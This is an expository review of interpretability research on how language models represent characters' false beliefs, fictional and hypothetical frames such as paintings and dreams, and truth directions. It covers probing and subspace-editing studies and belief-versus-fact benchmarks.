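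The model may well link each belief to the character who holds it. In Prakash and colleagues' account, the address stored at a drink includes the character, and the model presumably needs a similar link between "blue" and Anna. Steele and colleagues suggest that the router may be close to the pointer in a lookback, but say that confirming this would require intervening on attention itself. A text with two mistaken characters would also help show whether the model makes such links. The conflict texts have only one, so a router for belief in general is enough, and the model never has to choose between Anna's mistake and Ben's.

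The result may also not generalise far because the texts are a few short templates with a small set of colours, and the models are small by present standards. The 7B Qwen models met the researchers' accuracy requirements on only one of five samples of items, although the value slot transferred well on all five. Qwen2.5-14B met the requirements on every sample.

### Beliefs that the reader must work out

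The text about Anna states her belief outright, which Steele and colleagues call an asserted belief. A derived belief is one the reader has to infer. In their texts, the reader infers it from what a character saw. For example, if Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna, Carol should think the cup is blue. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B's answer changed to match in 99% of cases. When they added a sentence about who saw what to a text with an asserted belief, the Qwen models' answers didn't change, and 5% of Mistral's did.

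The model seems to take an extra step to reach a derived belief, then encode it much like an asserted one. In Qwen2.5-14B, a subspace trained on asserted beliefs had 74% of its usual control over derived ones, and a subspace trained on derived beliefs had 79% of its usual control over asserted ones. But the two eight-dimensional subspaces share only about three dimensions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was further trained to follow instructions, the subspace for asserted beliefs had only 47% of its usual control over derived ones.

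A text can also state a belief and then give the character a reason to change it. Steele and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o-mini with beliefs about an object's colour. If the character saw someone repaint the object, the model gave the new colour in 91% of cases. If the character did not see it, the model kept the stated colour in 84%. When the text restated the original belief after the character saw the repainting, the model always gave the stated colour.

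Beliefs about beliefs are harder. If Ben thinks the cup is blue and Anna knows it is red, what does Anna think Ben thinks? The base model Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 9% of the time and mostly gave the true colour instead, while the instruction-trained version scored 94%. But the base model reached almost 100% when the prompt led it through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, so its failure on the plain question doesn't show that it couldn't represent the nested belief.

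The 99% figure for derived beliefs also depends on a template that spells out who saw whom. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 open models a version of the false-belief task, which psychologists use to test whether people can attribute mistaken beliefs to others. One character puts an object in a box, and another moves it to a basket while the first is either present or away. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "box" and "basket".

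Only 14 of the 41 models reliably changed their predictions depending on whether the first character was present. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The best models reached 74.5%, compared with about 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. The largest models in the main sample had about 32 billion parameters, so these results don't show how current frontier models perform. Steele and colleagues found that even GPT-4o made no errors on their own visibility task.

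The wording of the final sentence also affected the answers. Both people and models were more likely to choose the old, incorrect location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". Trott and colleagues suggest that writers often use "thinks" when the belief is doubtful or false, and that models can learn this association from text. This complicates tests in which the belief is always false, as in the texts about Anna, because a general tendency to follow "thinks" with something false would also favour the right answer.

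### When the user is the one who is wrong

A model's training contains nothing about Anna's cup, so the text alone determines both its real colour and the colour she believes it is. But many beliefs that people express to a model concern the real world, and the model may have learned that they are false. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested such cases with KaBLE, a benchmark that includes questions of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The answer is yes whether or not p is true. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when p was true but only 64.4% when it was false.

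The published version of the study covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release about it, models released since GPT-4o were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. With statements about someone else, such as "Mary believes that", their accuracy fell by only 1.6%. This contrast is hard to reconcile with the study's conclusion that models cannot reliably distinguish belief from fact, because a model that lacked the distinction should have the same trouble with other people's beliefs.

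Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, propose instead that the models often answer whether a statement is true rather than whether the user believes it. They tested ten open models on 1,000 statements from KaBLE, replacing "believe" with 18 different expressions. Accuracy was 28 percentage points higher on true statements than on false ones with "believe", and 50 points higher with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher on false statements.

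In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of the responses checked the facts without being asked to. On false statements, those responses were right 25% of the time and the others 76%. This doesn't establish that fact-checking caused the errors, because the same features of a prompt might encourage both. Nguyen and Salim therefore told the models that their job was not to check facts but to answer the question about the user's stated belief. Accuracy on false statements rose from 48% to 81%, averaged over four expressions including "believe" and "think". An instruction to check the facts lowered it to 37%. In an earlier version of the work with nine models, *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, an instruction similar to the first raised accuracy from 51% to 88%.

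Part of the gain may come from making the question clearer. A third instruction, which also mentioned the user's stated belief but said the model may or may not check the facts, raised accuracy to 57%. Even so, the models already had the ability, since one added sentence could bring it out. The size of the problem also varied between models. With "believe" and no added instruction, Gemma 3 27B acknowledged 97% of the false beliefs and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B only 33%.

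The model makes this error by answering about the world when the question is about a belief, much as it defaults to reality when given a bare question. The competing value here comes from the model's training, not from another sentence in the text. It is not known whether the routers contribute to the error.

There is little evidence so far from inside the models. When Nguyen and Salim reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the claim while it answered, the model acknowledged 71% of the false beliefs, up from 59%, and remained almost as good at judging whether claims were true. The same change did little or nothing for eight of the other nine models and made Llama 3.2 3B slightly worse. *Mechanist* (2026) proposes that different attention heads, the units that carry out attention, handle world knowledge, personal beliefs and beliefs attributed to others, and that models confuse facts with beliefs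 when these heads interfere with each other. Its evidence includes experiments that disable the heads in Pythia models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters. Steele and colleagues found that even a 3B model could not reliably keep a stated belief apart from a conflicting fact, so these heads may not explain how larger models do it.

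## Paintings, films, dreams and hypotheticals

A text might give a cup a second colour for reasons other than a false belief. The cup could also be green in a painting, a dream, the past or a hypothetical situation. A model might handle all of these the way it handles beliefs, or it might treat each kind separately. It might also have no representation of such frames, and favour words that tend to occur near the words in the passage.

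### Vegetarian cats

An early test mostly supported the last, sceptical possibility. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, gave five models texts such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with" and compared the probabilities of "cabbages" and "fish". GPT-3 assigned the higher probability to the answer that fits the hypothetical in 71% of a large set of generated items, up from 15% when the first sentence was missing.

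A model could do this without representing a hypothetical world, because "cabbages" is a likely word anywhere near "vegetarians". The researchers therefore began the second sentence with "In reality", which makes "fish" the right answer. GPT-3's preference for the hypothetical answer fell to 28%, but the other four models' preferences hardly changed, with RoBERTa's, for example, falling from 61% to 57%. On a small set of items from a psychology experiment, even GPT-3's preference fell only from 69% to 56%.

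A further test replaced the cats with unspecified pets, so that knowledge about cats couldn't help. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they are not, so a following sentence that begins "In fact" should continue with fish. "Because the pets are vegetarians" should lead to cabbages instead. GPT-3 preferred fish in 48% of the "if" texts and 32% of the "because" texts. That was the largest difference among the five models on these items, but the word "vegetarians" clearly still had a strong influence on the answer.

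### Nine frames for one cup

Steele and colleagues avoided this problem in the companion to their study of beliefs by using arbitrary colours. A typical text reads "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." and ends with "Consider the cup". Neither colour is particularly associated with cups or paintings, and the two statements appear in random order. Besides the painting, the researchers used a film, a dream, a belief, reported speech, the past, yesterday, "possibly" and "if things were different". They repeated most of the Qwen2.5-3B experiments on Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B.

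At the final word "cup", linear probes on Qwen2.5-3B identified the real colour with 96% accuracy and the painted colour with 94%, compared with 25% for guessing. Across the nine frames, accuracy on the non-actual colour was 89% to 95%. When the researchers varied the wording of each frame, that accuracy fell to between 69% and 84%, still far above chance.

Despite these scores, a second experiment suggests that the model does not store both colours with the cup. The researchers added another object, such as a bowl, with its own real and painted colours. At the word "cup", probes identified the cup's colours only about 7 percentage points better than the bowl's, and the difference disappeared after roughly 16 sentences of filler. So the activations at "cup" contained information about which colours the passage mentions, but very little about which of them belong to the cup.

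Qwen2.5-3B still answered 85% of questions correctly when a text had two objects and two frames. It presumably looks up the relevant sentence once the question specifies an object and a frame. This is closer to hypothesis C (no standing model) than to B (one partial model per frame), and it resembles the results of the box experiments. Steele and colleagues also conclude that the model re-reads the colour from its source.

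The model seems to represent the kind of frame in a general way. A direction that separates reality from the painting at the word "cup" also separates them at the word "bowl". In texts that mention no colours, a direction that separates "in reality" from "in the movie" for some properties, such as height or wealth, also separates them for others, scoring 0.83 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.89 in Pythia.

### Training on one frame and testing on another

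The researchers tested whether the model uses a signal common to all frames. They used DAS to train an eight-dimensional subspace that changes the colour in one kind of frame, such as hypotheticals, then applied it without further training to texts about a belief or about yesterday.

They summarised the results with a transfer index:

index = (success on other frames − success of a random subspace) / (success on its own frame − success of a random subspace)

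An index of 0 means the trained subspace works no better on other frames than a random subspace of the same size, and an index of 1 means it works as well on them as on the frame it was trained for. The researchers decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as evidence of a shared mechanism.

| Model | Success on other frames | Transfer index (range over three runs) | Layer of the swap | Layers where attention heads write the colours to the output |
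|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81–85% | 0.73 (0.67–0.78) | 34 of 36 | 31–33 |
| Pythia-2.8B | about 92% | 0.885 (0.882–0.889) | 19 of 32 | 16–20 |
| Falcon3-3B | 79–84% | 0.711 (0.66–0.74) | 13 of 22 | 19–21 |

Random subspaces succeeded in only 28% to 38% of cases, so the transfer is real. A subspace trained on the past also worked in 81% to 90% of cases on the future, which was not among the original frames. However, the ranges for Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3 extend below 0.7. The test covered only five kinds of frame, and painting was the only fictional one. The evidence about films and dreams comes from probes.

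In all three models, subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than subspaces trained on the other frames. Steele and colleagues report this without explaining it. One possible reason is that a painted cup is a separate object made of paint, while Anna's belief and yesterday's colour both concern the real cup. Fauconnier, whose theory of mental spaces inspired the study, similarly connects a picture to its subject through a special image link. This explanation is a guess, because the study tested only one fictional frame.

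The researchers interpret the transfer as evidence that the frames share a router. But the training rewarded the donor's colour, so a subspace could also pass the test just by carrying a colour in a format common to all frames. This is a bigger concern for Qwen2.5-3B, where the swap came after the layers in which attention heads write the colours to the output, so the model may already have selected one. It is less of a concern for Falcon3, where the swap came well before those layers and the index was still 0.71.

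One control separates the two explanations. As in the study of beliefs, the researchers used a donor text with a different colour. The model usually switched to the colour in the original text's painting and gave the donor's colour in at most 13% of cases, as expected of a router. But they report this control for paintings, not for transfers from one kind of frame to another.

The texts are also too simple to show that the model can choose among several non-actual frames. Each contains reality and one alternative, so a signal meaning "not the real one" would be enough. In the passage about Anna's blue cup, the real red cup and the green cup in the painting, that signal would leave both the blue and green cups as candidates.

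### Hand-built and learned edits

For editing what a model represents, the comparison between hand-built and learned directions matters more than the transfer. In Qwen2.5-3B, as described earlier, the hand-built direction did no better than a random one, while a small learned subspace always worked. Over three runs, the hand-built direction averaged 59%, a random one 56% and a single learned direction 96%. In Pythia and Falcon3, a single learned direction reached 100%.

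A failed hand-built edit is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a representation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give reasons to be cautious about treating a successful learned edit as evidence of where the representation is. They compared the effects of learned edits with the effect of replacing the whole activation at the same place. A full replacement involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself passes on from there.

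Swapping a learned part of an activation often moves the answer further than swapping the whole activation. Let Δ be the difference between the donor's activation and the original, and let w describe how strongly the answer responds to a change in each direction. For small changes, swapping the whole activation moves the answer by w·Δ, and swapping only the part along a unit vector d moves it by (w·d)(d·Δ).

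Suppose there are two dimensions, with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). A full replacement moves the answer by 1. A swap along the direction halfway between Δ and w moves it by 1.207, because it leaves out the perpendicular direction, which would have moved the answer back by 0.207. The fact lies along Δ in this example, and a swap along Δ moves the answer by exactly 1, so the larger effect doesn't mean that the halfway direction represents the fact better. But training that always rewards a larger effect will lead to the halfway direction instead of Δ.

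This was common in real models. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and sentence position across six small models. The learned direction moved the answer significantly further than a full replacement at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, it had an effect even though they found no significant positive effect from full replacement, but most of these effects were small. The excess largely disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of full replacement instead. An untrained difference of averages had 0.88 times the total effect of full replacement on the tasks where they could compare the two.

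The training on paintings likewise rewarded making the donor's colour as probable as possible, so some of the learned subspace's advantage may come from the training. Replacing the whole activation at the same word would help show how much. If that also did little better than a random swap, the hand-built direction would be the more accurate guide to what the model does at that word. Success rates can also hide the problem, because they cannot exceed 100% however far an edit pushes the probabilities.

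### Changing the report without changing the conclusion

If an edit makes a model report that a blue cup in a text is red, one would expect the model to reason about a red cup as well. Steele and colleagues tested this with a sorting rule that sends blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. The text gave the object only one colour, so the model could not confuse colours from different frames. The researchers trained one subspace to change the colour the model reports and another to change the recipient it infers.

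| Model | Subspace trained to change | Reported colour changed | Recipient changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | the reported colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | the recipient | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B | the reported colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B | the recipient | 29% | 100% |

In Qwen2.5-3B, the edit appeared to work perfectly when the model was asked for the colour, but the model still sent the object to the original person. Steele and colleagues suggest that the model re-reads the colour through different features when it reports it and when it applies the rule. If so, editing the features used for one task would not affect the other.

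The layer at which the swaps were made could also explain much of the split. According to the methods section, the learned swaps in Qwen2.5-3B were made at layer 34 of 36, when the model may already have computed who gets the object. Changing the colour would then be too late to affect the conclusion. In Falcon3, with swaps at layer 13 of 22, changing the colour changed the recipient about half the time. Comparing these two models can't show whether the layer is responsible, because they differ in many other ways and each figure comes from a single training run. Pythia couldn't apply the rule at all. Repeating the experiment at several layers of one model would be a better test.

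The edit may have missed the features that the model reasons with, or it may have changed the answer after the reasoning was over. Either way, someone who checks only the reported value could wrongly conclude that the edit changed the model's reasoning.

### Frames inside frames

Ordinary sentences often combine frames. "Alice used to believe the cup was blue" describes a past belief and doesn't specify what colour she believes it is now. Capable models handled most such combinations almost perfectly, including "once said", "no longer believes", and what someone would believe if the lights were on.

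For past and present beliefs, the researchers looked inside models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 families. The two beliefs shared a value slot for the colour. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a subspace trained on one belief had at least 90% of its usual control over the other. But each belief had its own router. The router for the past belief made the model give the old colour every time and had no effect on questions about the present belief, and the reverse was also true. The researchers found the same pattern for a painting of a photograph, a photograph of a painting, and a painting within somebody's belief.

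One subspace can control beliefs, paintings and the past, yet past and present beliefs need separate ones, probably because DAS learns whatever distinguishes the alternatives in its training texts. A general signal for "not reality" is enough when the alternatives are reality and one other frame, but the subspace has to separate past from present when they are what Alice believed and what she believes now. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that their method isolates the distinction between the two frames by design, so it can't show whether the model builds the router for "used to believe" from parts for belief and for the past. They also leave open whether two separate non-actual frames, such as a painting and a belief about the real cup, have routers of their own.

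The exception was "might believe". When a text described someone who might believe the cup is blue but actually believes it is red, the models gave the right colour for the possible belief only 4% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. Most of the other answers gave the colour the person actually believes. Steele and colleagues describe this as collapsing the possible onto the actual.

The wording of the sentence may partly explain this. A cup painted green stays green in the painting whatever colour the real cup is. But "Alice might believe it is blue" usually means that the speaker doesn't know what she believes, so once the text adds that she believes it is red, a reader can reasonably drop the blue. The simpler "possibly" frame, which doesn't mention a belief, didn't cause the same problem for the probes. A fairer test would use a possibility that Alice's actual belief doesn't rule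 out, such as what she might have believed if she had arrived earlier.

### What this means for the linguists' dispute

Steele and colleagues present their results as evidence on an old disagreement about how to analyze these contexts. Formal semanticists, who use logic to describe meaning, distinguish them by the inferences each allows. Fauconnier treats them all as mental spaces, which a speaker opens, fills in and connects in the same way.

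The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. In their MIT lecture notes, von Fintel and Heim introduce fiction, belief, possibility and counterfactuals together, as ways to talk about worlds other than the actual one. "In the world of Sherlock Holmes, a detective lives at 221B Baker Street" is true if a detective lives there in the world the stories describe. The opening phrase is an operator, an expression that changes the world in which the reader evaluates the rest of the sentence. "Anna believes" and "possibly" are also operators, and tense similarly changes the time of evaluation. A formal semanticist could therefore expect all of these to share a mechanism and differ in which worlds or times they select.

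The models' activations fit that picture about as well as they fit Fauconnier's. Probes for the type of frame transferred much better between frames of the same class, such as past and yesterday, than between classes (0.89 to 0.92 versus 0.53 to 0.76). So the activations have something in common across frames but also preserve some of the distinctions semanticists draw. Belief, which many semanticists consider a special case, was no further from hypotheticals than other classes typically were from one another.

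But the experiments did not test a feature that many accounts treat as peculiar to verbs like "think", which is that the words describing what someone believes can be either the speaker's or the believer's. In Fauconnier's example, Ursula meets James Bond, who is using the name Earl Grey and posing as a wealthy tea importer, and she finds him handsome. Someone who knows his identity can truthfully say that Ursula thinks the top British spy is handsome, although she would not put it that way herself. Fauconnier argues that this double reading arises in every kind of space, including films and counterfactuals, because a speaker can always identify something in one space by describing its counterpart in another.

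A cup that everyone calls "the cup" cannot produce this ambiguity. A test would need texts that describe the same object differently in different frames, and questions that use the description from the wrong frame.

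## Fictional and false statements in tests for a truth direction

Only the text determines the colour of Anna's cup, but a model can compare many other claims, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", with what it learned in training. In many models, the activations for true and false sentences of this kind separate along a line called a truth direction. If this line marked what the model represents as real, an experimenter could use it to distinguish the frame of reality from all the others.

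Much of this research builds on *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. They averaged a model's activations for many true statements, did the same for false ones, and took the difference as the truth direction. According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses this direction. They asked the model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" is true, moved its activations from the true side to the false side, and compared the answers. They also found that the direction seemed to differ between closely related statements, such as positive and negative claims about cities.

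### How training on text could produce a truth direction

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that the truth direction arises because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the earth is flat. A model that detects the first false claim can therefore better predict the second.

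To study this in isolation, the researchers built training texts of two claims each, such as "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. Neither style nor topic reveals which kind a text is, so a model can judge the second claim only by checking the first.

A model that has memorised the correct answers but ignores the first claim can give the second correct answer a probability of only about ρ. A model that checks the first claim can be certain after a true one and spread its guesses after a false one. When there are very many possible answers, checking reduces the average prediction loss by

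H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. The gain is largest, at one bit, when half the texts are true. In the main experiments ρ was 0.99, which makes it only about 0.08 bits.

The simplest version of their network checks a claim as follows:

1. It memorises the facts, so that "capital of France" adds a signal for "Paris".
2. It also learns opposing signals. "Capital of France" adds +Paris and −France, while the word "Paris" adds −Paris and +France.
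3. If the text gives the capital as Paris, these signals cancel. If the text gives it as Rome, the network is left with +Paris, −Rome, −France and +Italy, so the activation is a longer vector.
4. The network then normalises the activation, a standard step that rescales it to a fixed length. A longer vector shrinks more, which weakens the prediction of the second answer. The same step makes true and false texts separable by a flat boundary, which gives the network a truth direction.

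The squared length is greater after a false claim than after a true one by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂, where α₁ and α₂ are the strengths of the two signals for countries, and β₁ and β₂ are the strengths of the two signals for capitals.

A full one-layer network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of text, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. The direction still appeared when only one text in a thousand was false, but not when every text was true. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences went through the same two stages.

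A direction that arises this way reflects whether a claim matches what the model has memorised, so "true" means the answer that the training text usually gives for a subject. If most writers repeat the same mistake, the mistake falls on the true side. A famous fictional fact, such as Sherlock Holmes's address, presumably falls there too, because nearly every text that mentions it gives the same answer. Anna's cup has no usual colour, so the model has nothing memorised to compare "the cup is red" with.

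Llama-3-8B behaves partly as this account predicts. The correct word in a statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Moving the activations towards the true side tended to make the correct word more probable, even after false sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possibility, and think large models are unlikely to work in exactly this way.

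Their evidence that false claims cluster in real text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, about 2% of the events were labelled "certainly false", and pairs of events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. But labels of this type normally record whether an event happened according to the article. The true sentence "police arrested nobody" contains an arrest that did not happen, so such events can cluster in an article that makes no false statements.

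Nitish Joshi and colleagues had earlier proposed that models learn to imitate truthful and untruthful personas. As Ravfogel and colleagues describe this account, a model recognises the persona from its style, such as the formal prose of an encyclopedia or the casual tone of a social media post. The networks trained on pairs of claims had no style to rely on and still learned the distinction. But on both accounts, the model improves its predictions by inferring how reliable the source is. One true-or-false signal is enough for the artificial texts, because both claims in a text are reliable or neither is. A story with a mistaken character and a reliable narrator would need a separate signal for each, and a similar problem arises when a model plays a role.

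### Cities that do not exist

A line running from false to true has no obvious place for a statement that is neither. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested how probes classify statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They used 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, and statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They gave three kinds of true-false probe a rule that let each one abstain unless exactly one label fitted. The probes still often classified statements about invented things as true or false with high confidence.

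Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead train three probes, one each for true, false and neither, and combine their scores. Their method also uses every word of a statement, while most earlier probes used only the last. It classified statements more accurately than the two-way probes and transferred better between subjects. Its directions for true and false were far from opposite, with an effective rank of 1.93, where 1 would mean they lie on a single line and 2 would mean they are perpendicular. The researchers conclude that models encode a third signal, distinct from both truth and falsehood.

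That signal could be unfamiliarity. A probe can tell Staakess from Riga because one is a strange string of letters, without any information about truth. This could also explain part of the angle between the other two directions, because each has to separate its own class from the strange names as well. The researchers showed that moving activations along the direction for "true" affects the probability of the correct word more than that of a random word, but they did not report the same test for "neither".

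Fictional places help with this problem because they are unreal but familiar. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared them with invented places in tests of 21 open models. One of their fictional statements puts Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants, in the Pacific Ocean. In their method, P-StaT, they ask a model whether a real statement is true, false or neither, then ask again after showing it a list of 100 fictional or invented statements. The model has retracted a true statement if it calls the statement true the first time but not the second.

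The table gives the median share of true statements that the models retracted.

| Statements in the list | Example | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, with spelling patterns like those of real statements | Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, with spelling patterns like those of fictional statements | Eustapor is in Oklanian | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional, whether true or false in the story | | 0.27 | 0.34 |
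| Fictional, true in the story | Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The models retracted far fewer statements about cities after familiar fiction than after invented places. The pattern was less clear for medicines.

This order fits Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation. The statement about Bikini Bottom matches what a model has memorised, so a list of such statements resembles reliable text, unlike a list of statements about invented places. Dies and colleagues did not test that explanation, though, and a hundred lines about places like Norminsk might also make any model treat the whole input as nonsense.

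Even a rate of 0.17 is high for a model that keeps fiction apart from reality, because Bikini Bottom has no bearing on where Surat is. But the lists had no label such as "in the cartoon", so the models had to infer the fictional setting. Some of the retracted statements were also ambiguous, such as the one that Lima is in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio.

### Relabelling a probe and changing a prompt

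Dies and colleagues also ran a version of the test on probes. They retrained a probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true, then measured the share of actually true statements that it no longer classified as true. This share stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for word definitions.

Relabelling statements only moves the boundary that the researchers fit to the model's activations, which stay the same. The activations have thousands of dimensions, so a new boundary can usually include Bikini Bottom without excluding Surat. A list in the prompt, by contrast, changes the model's input, so it can change the activations as well as the answer. These numbers therefore don't show that the models' internal representations are stable and only their answers change.

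To connect the two tests, a researcher could apply the original probe to the activations the model produces after the list. Suppose the model no longer outputs that Surat is in India. If the probe still classifies the statement as true, the list probably affected a later step, such as the choice between the three answers. If the probe's classification changes too, the list affected what the probe measures.

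### Events that could not happen

A story can also describe something that could never happen, which is different from a statement that is false but could have been true. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for this distinction inside models using four categories of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with "yesterday" inconceivable, because the last phrase does not describe an event.

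For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences between the activations for matched sentences, much as Marks and Tegmark did for true and false. They then used these directions to sort pairs of sentences from other datasets, which contained different kinds of impossibility. In models with at least two billion parameters, this worked at least as well as sorting by the probability the model gave each sentence, and sometimes much better. Both during training and from layer to layer, the distinction between inconceivable events and all others appeared first, and the one between improbable and impossible events appeared last.

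The directions also matched people's uncertainty. In one study, everyone judged that a person could stay awake for five hours, 53% thought five days was possible, and 5% thought five years was. A statistical model based on the directions in Gemma-2-9B predicted 94%, 67% and 25%. A model based on sentence probability predicted about 60% for all three.

A false statement can describe something possible. The statement that Palembang is in the Dominican Republic, for example, is false but breaks no law of nature. A truth probe could still learn to detect plausibility if the false statements in its training data were less plausible than the true ones.

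Lepori and colleagues used sentences without a story around them, so their results do not show whether a story can change a sentence's category. The peanut in Nieuwland and Van Berkum's experiment fell in love, which is impossible for a real peanut but normal in the cartoon. If putting the story first moved the activations for that sentence towards "probable", the directions would depend on what is possible in the story. Otherwise, they would seem to depend on what is possible in reality.

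### What else a probe might track

Researchers who train a probe on labelled statements need claims whose truth is beyond dispute. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that for such claims truth coincides with many other properties. A probe might score highly by tracking whether a sentence is true and commonly believed, whether it is true or appears in textbooks, or whether a particular person believes it. In the last case, the experimenter would mistake that person's beliefs for the facts.

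Their experiments give a simpler example of the problem. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B with a method from Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, whose datasets contained almost no negations. The probes classified 81% to 83% of a set of scientific facts correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". That is worse than guessing, as expected if the probes largely ignore the "doesn't". After the researchers added the original facts and some other negated sentences to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%.

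Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, respond by attributing the problem to weaker models. They trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions. They counted any score above 0.5 as success, which is a low threshold because guessing gives 0.5. They also showed that the probes don't create the direction by themselves. On one topic, every probe scored a perfect 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy with random weights.

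In another of their tests, probes trained on facts about the world could also distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the relevant information was in a passage in the prompt. This is only weak evidence that the same direction covers both what is true in reality and what is true according to a text, because the passages came from datasets of science questions, yes-or-no questions and news, and most of them were presumably true. A passage from a novel, or one with deliberate errors, would be a better test.

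The probes did about as well on Llama-3.1-8B when three of the five worked examples in a prompt were wrong as when all five were right. This looks inconsistent with the sensitivity to false sentences that Ravfogel and colleagues found, but they measured final predictions, while the probes read a layer less than halfway through the network. Bao and colleagues cite earlier work in which false examples had little effect on early layers, which could explain the difference.

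These results answer the objection about negation for the stronger models, but not the objection that truth coincides with other properties. Bao and colleagues accept that their probes probably capture the overlap between facts and widely held beliefs.

### A probe that found Alice's opinion

One way to avoid the need for undisputed claims is to train without labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses pairs of texts such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". If x⁺ and x⁻ are the two texts and p is the probe's output, training minimises

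[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalises a probe whose two outputs do not add up to 1, and the second penalises one whose outputs are both close to 0.5. The method relies on exactly one of the two answers being true.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that every yes-or-no feature of the questions meets these requirements just as well as truth does. For example, let h be 1 for questions that mention an animal and 0 for all others. A probe that outputs h for the "yes" text and 1 − h for the "no" text makes both terms zero, whatever the right answers are.

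They then showed that this happens in practice with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Each text contained a film review and a verdict that the review was positive or negative. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, many CCS probes learned to distinguish those words instead of positive and negative reviews. In a more realistic version, the text said whether Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The probes predicted her opinion accurately but did poorly at predicting whether the review was positive.

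In a plot of the model's activations, the texts were grouped mainly by Alice's opinion and, within each group, by the content of the review. The model therefore represented both, and the method found the more prominent one. The prompt also introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and ended with a sentence that began "I think it is". A speaker in that text would be expected to repeat Alice's verdict, so the probes may have found the answer that the prompt made most likely.

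In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice's general attitude without giving her opinion of each text. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes learned her opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) reports that this did not replicate on Mistral-7B, where most CCS probes remained accurate, so the effect may depend on the model. The proof still holds, because it concerns which probes the training rule allows, not which one a particular run will find.

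### When a representation would count as a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann also reject the argument that a system trained only to predict words cannot track truth. An investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies, and accurate representations of the world could help a model predict text in the same way. In their later article, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling a representation belief-like, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

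- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it gives compatible verdicts on a statement, its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other statements.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when it produces text.

A coherent representation need not be of the real world. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "true at world w" is also coherent, and w could be the world of a novel. A representation of one fictional world could also be uniform across subjects. Accuracy ties the representation to the real world, but only if the test includes statements whose truth differs between the real world and the alternatives, such as common misconceptions or claims that are true in a famous story but false in fact.

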